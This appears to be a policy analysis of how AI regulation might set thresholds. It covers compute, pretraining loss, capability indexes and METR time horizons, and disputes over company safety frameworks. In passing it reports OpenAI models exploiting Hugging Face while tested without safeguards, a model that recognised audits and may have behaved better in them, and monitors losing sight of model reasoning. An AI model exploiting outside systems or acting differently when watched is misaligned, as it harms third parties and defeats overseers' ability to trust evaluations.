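Developers can get some warning by training a series of small models and extending the trend, but this method has a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell on only 18. On the others, it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as the models improved.

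Researchers at Apple had more success by predicting scores directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the formula

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

where *Q* is accuracy (adjusted for lucky guesses), *C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants fitted separately for each test. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. A model that starts at 2% accuracy would then go to 14%, 38%, 61% and 78%. The curve is smooth but has a steep middle, and a company that happened to train only the first and fourth of these models would think it had seen a leap.

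Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted results for runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their average error over 12 tests was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems. But they left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those results were too noisy. The method can therefore forecast how quickly an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear, which would be more useful for a regulator to know.

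van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from models that fail completely. They show a model part of the worked solution, so that even a weak one sometimes succeeds, and measure how much less help larger models need. In their best case, they used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much. It got 25.9% on school mathematics problems, and the forecast was within 3 points, while an ordinary forecast was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

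This is impressive, but someone has to supply a correct solution to every problem, and the most accurate version also needs a stronger model as a teacher. Both are easy to find for school mathematics. But a government might reasonably hesitate to write out the steps for making a pathogen, and nobody can supply a solution to a task that no person has completed.

The two methods would need trial runs of very different sizes. At the distance that Krajewski and colleagues tested, Larch's maker would need a run of about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15% of Larch's total compute. With hints and a thousandfold gap, 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP would be enough. But all these error figures come from ordinary benchmarks and fairly small models, so the errors for a dangerous skill in a model of Larch's size could be much larger.

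A forecast made for one company's models may fail for another's. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses the first fifth of a training run to predict the rest. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for a standard formula based on loss, even though the formula was given the true future loss. The standard formula's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones.

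Loss can still be useful when nobody can forecast what a model will do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on evidence that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to predict. If Larch's maker pretrains a second model on the same data to the same loss, a regulator has some reason to expect it to have similar abilities before any further training. If the second model reaches a lower loss than any earlier model, the regulator has no tested model to compare it with.

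### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, describing a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two skills separately. For exploiting known weaknesses, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was very probably ahead, but by an uncertain amount.

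Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding software flaws on a fixed budget, though it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. Serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

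Poor tests can hide a jump as well as create the appearance of one. Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because both scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a clear gap.

Whether a model looks like a jump in capability also depends on the trend it is compared with. Epoch AI measured progress against the calendar. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model did not break the trend once you account for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to make models bigger. He still thinks it crossed a threshold at which AI hacking became quite scary. His view is compatible with Epoch AI's, because a model can be as good as its size would predict and still arrive months earlier than expected.

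### Where a line can go

A capability stage is most likely to mark a real step when it covers a narrow skill, such as taking over a network without help. Broad stages are much less likely to, because different abilities appear at different times. Mythos Preview pulled ahead in one half of hacking but not clearly in the other, so it would be surprising if all the abilities people include in AGI arrived together. A legislature can still use AGI as a threshold, but that threshold is unlikely to mark a natural boundary.

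For a narrow skill, the amount of warning depends on whether the threshold is based on finished tasks or on the steps within them. Suppose a model gets 80% of steps right in a ten-step attack, and each year's new version halves the error rate. Later versions will finish half their attempts once they get about 93% of steps right, which will take around 19 months. A threshold at 80% of steps would give the regulator those 19 months to prepare, but the model would already be finishing one attempt in nine. If even one success would be a disaster, the threshold has to be lower. At 60% of steps, a model finishes about one attempt in 170, and the regulator gains another year. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms, since some models that reach 60% will never get much further.

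These dates assume steady progress. A regulator who had used the earlier trend to schedule new duties for AI that can exploit software flaws would have been about seven months late for Mythos Preview.

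## Which continuous measure tracks capability best?

A capability index tracks what finished models can do more closely than training compute or pretraining loss does, but a developer learns the score only after training. The developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Loss falls between the two, both in how early it is available and in how closely it tracks capability. METR's time horizon, another measure that is often discussed, expresses test results as the length of the tasks a model can finish, mostly in software.

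| | How people calculate it | When the developer knows it | What it misses | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Count the operations used in training | Roughly, before training | Better methods and data, and computation during use | Partly, from chips and electricity |
| **Pretraining loss** | Average −ln *p* over text new to the model | During pretraining | Anything the model learns later | Only with the model as it stood after pretraining |
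| **Capability index** | Fit one score to results on many benchmarks | After training | Skills that few benchmarks cover | Yes, once the model is available |
| **Time horizon** | Find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time | After training | Most skills outside software | Yes, but at high cost |

### Training compute and better methods

The same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, because researchers improve the design of models, the training methods and the data. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a developer who wanted to match an existing model *t* months later would need

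C(*t*) = C(0) × 2^(−*t*/8)

Training Larch took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Three years later, a rival could train an equally good model with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what Alder took. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, so the rival might need anywhere from 7 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The estimate also predates most of the gains from reinforcement learning, and progress may be faster now. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the pretraining methods that became available in 2026 alone are worth about as much as tripling compute.

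Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show that training compute can be a poor measure of capability. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It scores 114.6. DeepSeek-V3 took about 30% more compute than PaLM, and its March 2025 version scores 136.5. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scores only 127.7, and the 90% intervals for the two models don't overlap. Any compute threshold that covered DeepSeek-V3 would therefore also cover Llama 3.1 405B, the weaker model.

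Compute tracks capability better when the methods stay the same. If Larch's maker trains a second model on similar data with ten times the compute, it can expect a lower loss and usually better test results. But regulators have to compare models from different companies and years, whose methods may differ.

Reinforcement learning weakens the link further because an operation used for it has a different effect from one used for pretraining. In pretraining, a model can learn a little from every token it reads. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the upper limit at about 16 bits per token, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. In reinforcement learning, a mark of right or wrong provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. The model therefore learns far less per operation, but what it learns can greatly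 raise its test scores. A total that combines both kinds of operation doesn't distinguish between them.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. Larch has 100 billion parameters, so writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP either way. An index can partly account for this. For example, Epoch AI lists its score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the 64,000 tokens of reasoning that testers allowed.

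### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, backslashN reports.

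This is the strongest evidence so far against relying on the American compute threshold. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, but its models below that figure are not frontier models, however capable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on its own pace of research. Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The total compute used to train one model has nevertheless become a less informative measure of its capability.

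McCandlish did not name the models or give a figure for any of them. "Most" allows exceptions, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. It's also unclear whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts.

Outsiders had little chance of working this out. Nesov had estimated from prices and hardware that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, then cut the estimate to about 25,000 after the disclosure. A regulator with a data centre's records could make a much more accurate estimate, but public estimates for closed models can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

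McCandlish also gave an example of the threshold failing. According to IT之家, he said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, outside regulation. This could happen under SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents involving their frontier models, a category that excludes models below the threshold. But IT之家's account doesn't describe the incident or give the model's name or training compute, so readers can't tell whether the threshold was the only reason the law didn't apply. That makes the example weaker evidence than the figures for Claude.

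### Pachocki's proposal

Loss partly solves the problem that compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. If a developer finds a way to predict text equally well with a third of the compute, the compute falls but the loss stays the same. Developers can measure loss during pretraining and can usually forecast it from smaller runs.

Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a computer can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits if the model gave it probability *p*, so a model that predicts better needs fewer bits.

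On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that model, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, where perplexity is the equivalent number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step. This change is more significant than it sounds because most tokens are easy to predict, so the remaining improvement has to come from the difficult ones.

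Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki gives the example of a successor to today's monitors of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Once developers had met the milestone, they would set another limit further down the curve.

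OpenAI noticed the abilities linked to points on the curve after its models had reached those points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities rather than the point where a known danger begins.

### Kaplan's reply

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the figures for four models, and Epoch AI's public index ranks them in the same order.

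| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 (August 2024 version) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index and 10 points higher on Epoch AI's. The difference is too large to be test noise, since the two models' intervals on the public index don't overlap. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

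Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists three successive versions of Claude Sonnet as 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their losses were almost identical at 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Claude Opus 5.5, released the next month, had a higher loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4.

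Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could make their loss look worse without making the product much worse. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push them towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Kaplan cites automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. These are only four models from one company. Kaplan also acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audits than it would elsewhere.

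The first objection applies less to Pachocki's proposal than to a limit on loss alone, because the proposal includes other measurements. Loss may also be a good measure of the risk that most worries Pachocki, which is that monitors will no longer be able to follow models' reasoning. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but thinks that the AI systems used as monitors will improve too. A regulator mainly concerned with that risk might reasonably prefer a model's loss to its index score.

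Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. This is sensible, but it makes the rule harder to write, because developers need to agree beforehand which measure counts if only one of loss and the index is above its limit.

### Comparing losses from different companies

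The losses reported by Anthropic and OpenAI aren't comparable, because each company measured loss on its own code and with its own way of dividing text into tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, which would correspond to typical probabilities of 79% and 47% for the right token. Yet the two models score 179.4 and 176.4 on Anthropic's index.

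The way a model divides text into tokens affects its loss, because loss is an average per token. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text (about 1,000 English characters) and predict it equally well, each with a total −ln *p* of 200. The first model divides the text into 250 tokens and the second into 400.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First model** | 250 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
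| **Second model** | 400 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second model and allow the first, though neither predicts the text any better. Loss per byte removes the difference:

loss per byte = loss per token × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a token limit that doesn't adjust for this would make Anthropic look closer to the limit. Several people at OpenAI replied that the adjustment is not hard, and the arithmetic, at least, is easy.

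The same problem could affect OpenAI's own curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it should, and the flat part of the curve would hide some progress.

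Using the same text is harder than using the same unit. Code full of standard phrases is easier to predict than a novel, and a model trained on a lot of code will do better on code than its general ability would suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this problem with OpenAI's figures, since OpenAI trained its recent models with more focus on code. OpenAI also admits that its test text is small.

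A shared test would need an independent body to collect new text of several kinds and keep it secret, so that nobody could train on it. Developers would have to let that body see the probabilities their models give to each token straight after pretraining, which they don't normally share with outsiders. The body would also have to decide how much of the text should be code, and a company could reasonably object to a mix that favoured its competitor.

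### How much capability does a given loss represent?

Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 152. A regulator watching only the loss would have concluded that OpenAI had almost stopped making progress.

The reverse happened in 2026. Cotra and Denain found that loss was falling about seven times as fast as before, and 机器之心 gives their range as roughly 4 to 10 times. But the index sped up much less. If a fixed drop in loss always produced the same gain in index points, the two should have sped up together. But index points aren't a natural unit, and moving from 170 to 171 may be a bigger step than moving from 130 to 131. The comparison shows that the relationship between the two measures is unstable, not that the recent gains in pretraining matter little.

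The best estimate of how fast capability grows at a fixed loss comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their loss in a way that doesn't depend on tokens, using web pages, code and other text that was all newer than the models' training data, and then fitted the equation

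index score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The constant *c*, the gain per year for models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained over the same period (interval 35% to 75%).

After two years at the same loss, models would gain about 14 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and o1. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models, which is far from certain. Developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more money and staff into later training, so progress might slow by less than half. Progress might also slow by more, because makers of open models often train on answers written by stronger models, and a limit would leave them with fewer stronger models to learn from.

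The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, so loss is quite informative when a regulator also knows a model's age. The result also weakens Ord's objection, at least for open models. Scores on the three mixes of text were strongly correlated, and the choice of mix made little difference to the 52% figure.

All these comparisons use the index as the ground truth and measure how well loss matches it. This is reasonable for skills that the benchmarks cover. But an ability that no benchmark tests, such as planning without visible reasoning, could improve as loss falls and leave the index unchanged. Part of the case for loss is that it might warn of abilities nobody has thought to test, and comparing it with the index can't show whether it does.

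### How an index merges benchmarks

An ordinary average of test results is misleading when models take different tests, because a model can raise its average by taking only easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this through item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, explains that the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale and can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests. In its simplest form,

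expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply results rise as models improve. When *C* equals *D*, the model gets half marks.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one 150, both with *a* = 0.1. If Larch takes only the easy one and gets 88%, and a rival takes only the hard one and gets 27%, the formula gives both a capability of about 140. Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the results. This works only if enough models have taken several of the same benchmarks.

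The numbers on the scale are a convention, like degrees Celsius. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. A legal threshold of 160 would therefore be defined by its distance from two old models, and someone would still have to find out what a model at 160 can do.

Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. If Larch's capability rose from 160 to 170, its result on the easy benchmark would go from 98% to 99%, and a few badly written questions could hide the change. Similarly, Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, although the two models are nearly 12 points apart on the index. About 6.5% of the MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

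Whoever runs the index therefore has to keep adding harder tests, and refitting the results each time can change old scores. This doesn't matter much for research, but a model just below a legal threshold could end up above it without having changed.

The choice of tests also affects the results. According to the *Epoch AI* page of the same notes, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. o3 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 8.5 points in Anthropic's version and by 5 in Epoch AI's. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's calculation without its private tests, but keeping the tests private prevents other developers from training on the questions. Anthropic also ran Claude with its best internal settings, but had to run OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public.

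The most serious fault for safety is that a single score can hide one dangerous skill. Alder, the pathogen specialist, might score very high on one biology benchmark and fail forty others. The method would rate Alder as a weak model with one odd result. Adding more biology tests would raise Alder's score, but the score would then depend even more on which subjects the index includes. A high score can also overstate the danger. If Larch's maker carefully removed everything about pathogens from the training data, Larch could have a very high index score and still be no help to someone trying to make a weapon.

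### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a unit that people outside the field can understand. METR gives people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. A simple version is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose Larch has a horizon of four hours and *b* is 1. It would finish 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon refers to human working time, so Larch might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

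METR estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI finds that the horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time to about five months. The growth of the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024. Both measures show that progress got faster, but a regulator scheduling new duties would get quite different dates depending on which one it used.

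A 50% success rate is also an odd standard for a rule about danger. A company that wants to replace its accountants needs a model that is nearly always right, while a thief who can try a hundred times may need only one success. On the same curve, Larch's horizon is one hour at 80% reliability and 36 hours at 10%, so a law would have to specify which reliability level applies.

A 2025 forum post, *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, objects that the tasks differ in more than length. Short ones tend to be easy, such as looking something up online, while long ones tend to need expert knowledge of machine learning. A model could therefore gain a longer horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at staying on course through a long job. To separate the two, testers would need long tasks that are simple and short ones that require expertise.

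Longer horizons also take more work to measure. To test whether a model could do a week's work, METR might want 50 tasks that each take a person 40 hours, with three people attempting each one. That is 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years for one full-time employee, before any model is tested. If models kept doubling their horizons every five months, the best would go from one-week tasks to one-month tasks in about ten months, so METR would soon need a new set.

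## Which triggers are easiest to game?

The easiest triggers to game are capability levels that a company writes and judges itself. A limit on pretraining loss would probably come next, since a developer could very easily make its loss worse. Training compute is harder to fake, but a developer can sometimes arrange a project so that less of the compute counts.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. OpenAI had little reason to distort its loss figures before anyone proposed a limit based on them, so their past accuracy in tracking capability is only a rough guide to how well they would work in a rule.

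Suppose a rule covers any "general" model that scores above 80% on a biology test. The maker of one such model, Larch, could try to escape the rule in three ways. It could dispute the word "general". It could lower the score without changing Larch, by testing it under unfavorable conditions. Or it could change the system itself, by splitting Larch into several narrower models. Changing the system isn't always gaming, however. Removing Larch's knowledge of pathogens to get its score below 80% would serve the rule's purpose.

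### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but couldn't rule it out, because the model had met the pass marks on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks. On one of them, a set of simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

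OpenAI therefore applied its safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required people who often used the riskier hacking functions to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back full access for other companies' software, which would have let people automate their use of the model at scale.

The dispute was about protections against misalignment, which here means the model itself working against OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework sets out each level in a table. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires these protections for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column next to it describes models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

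OpenAI treated the phrase in the risk column as a condition on the safeguard. In a system card note, it called its own wording ambiguous and said the protections were necessary only for a model with both abilities. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. If the safeguard had no such condition, OpenAI did not meet it, because it admitted that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for the report the framework calls for.

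The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

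OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies and expert judgement. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, separately tested it on multi-stage attacks.

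The critics have the better reading of the text. The framework has another table for abilities that OpenAI is still studying, and its entry on long-range autonomy lists a misalignment report as the response if a model is High in any tracked field. The table calls these responses "potential", which slightly supports OpenAI's reading. That reading isn't absurd, because a safeguard should match the risk it addresses. But under the framework, OpenAI could have argued in a misalignment report that the model lacked autonomous capability. It would have needed evidence for that claim, and it had no robust test to provide any.

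The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Gallagher mentions no official decision in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a later account that draws on the Midas Project's own tracking, and notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

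In this case, outsiders could spot the problem because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have been trying to escape every safeguard, since it could have rated the model below High and used the uncertain evidence as an excuse.

### Companies that changed their levels

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggests one possible remedy, recommending that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with a numerical threshold, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

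People therefore still argued about which models the rule covered, even though it used a number. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have made the model more honest, trained it to do well on this test, or been lucky. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance could move a score of 49% by about 3 points either way. A single score just under a threshold isn't good evidence of gaming.

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion because it thought the problem needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. It dropped the Low and Medium levels because, it said, they played no part in its decisions. It also split model autonomy into three categories. One of these, AI self-improvement, remained a tracked field with its own levels. Another, long-range autonomy, became a subject for further research because OpenAI thought its account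 of the danger was not yet mature. Ten months later, OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on long-range autonomy, an ability for which it still had no robust test.

The reasons are mostly plausible individually, but critics noticed that the changes tended to narrow what the framework covered. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks and that its published list of changes was incomplete. OpenAI also gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, though it at least disclosed this possible retreat in advance. It may adjust them only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

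The same framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, it introduced stricter controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI released Astra two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

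A partial pause is less than a halt, unless the new controls count as the safeguards that OpenAI had to specify, and OpenAI decides whether they do. Its plan to rewrite its rules followed a July incident in which OpenAI models exploited the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of state attorneys general complains that OpenAI had been testing the models without their usual safeguards in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet.

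Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 and reworded its research threshold three times in 2026. Its largest change was dropping its commitment to pause. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

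Karnofsky's account suggests that a stricter consequence can make a trigger less reliable. If crossing the threshold would cost a company billions, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Removing the penalty makes it easier for them to answer honestly, but less then depends on their answer.

A company can also choose which of its promises the law will enforce. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If so, Anthropic could drop a safeguard from its more detailed policy without breaking the promises that California enforces.

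### What counts as one training run?

A compute threshold avoids terms as vague as "High", but someone still has to decide where one model's training ends and another's begins. Companies and their critics already disagree about this under the companies' own frameworks. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons at length. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%.

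Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had done further evaluations. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

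Distillation raises the same question for compute. In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student" that keeps most of the teacher's ability. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a company could train a teacher above the EU's threshold but sell only the student in the EU.

Suppose a teacher model has 500 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company uses it to generate 4 trillion tokens of text, then trains a student model with 50 billion parameters on that text. The student's compute total depends on which of these steps the law counts.

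| What the total includes | Total | Over the EU's 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Also writing the training text | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Also training the teacher | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

The EU's rule on synthetic data counts the compute used to generate the text, which more than quadruples the student's total but still leaves it under the threshold. California's definition mentions neither that compute nor the teacher. Adding all of the teacher's training compute would put the student over the threshold, but it would do the same to a tiny student that runs on a phone and can do very little. Harned notes that the EU can also judge a model by benchmarks and other technical evidence, an option California's law lacks.

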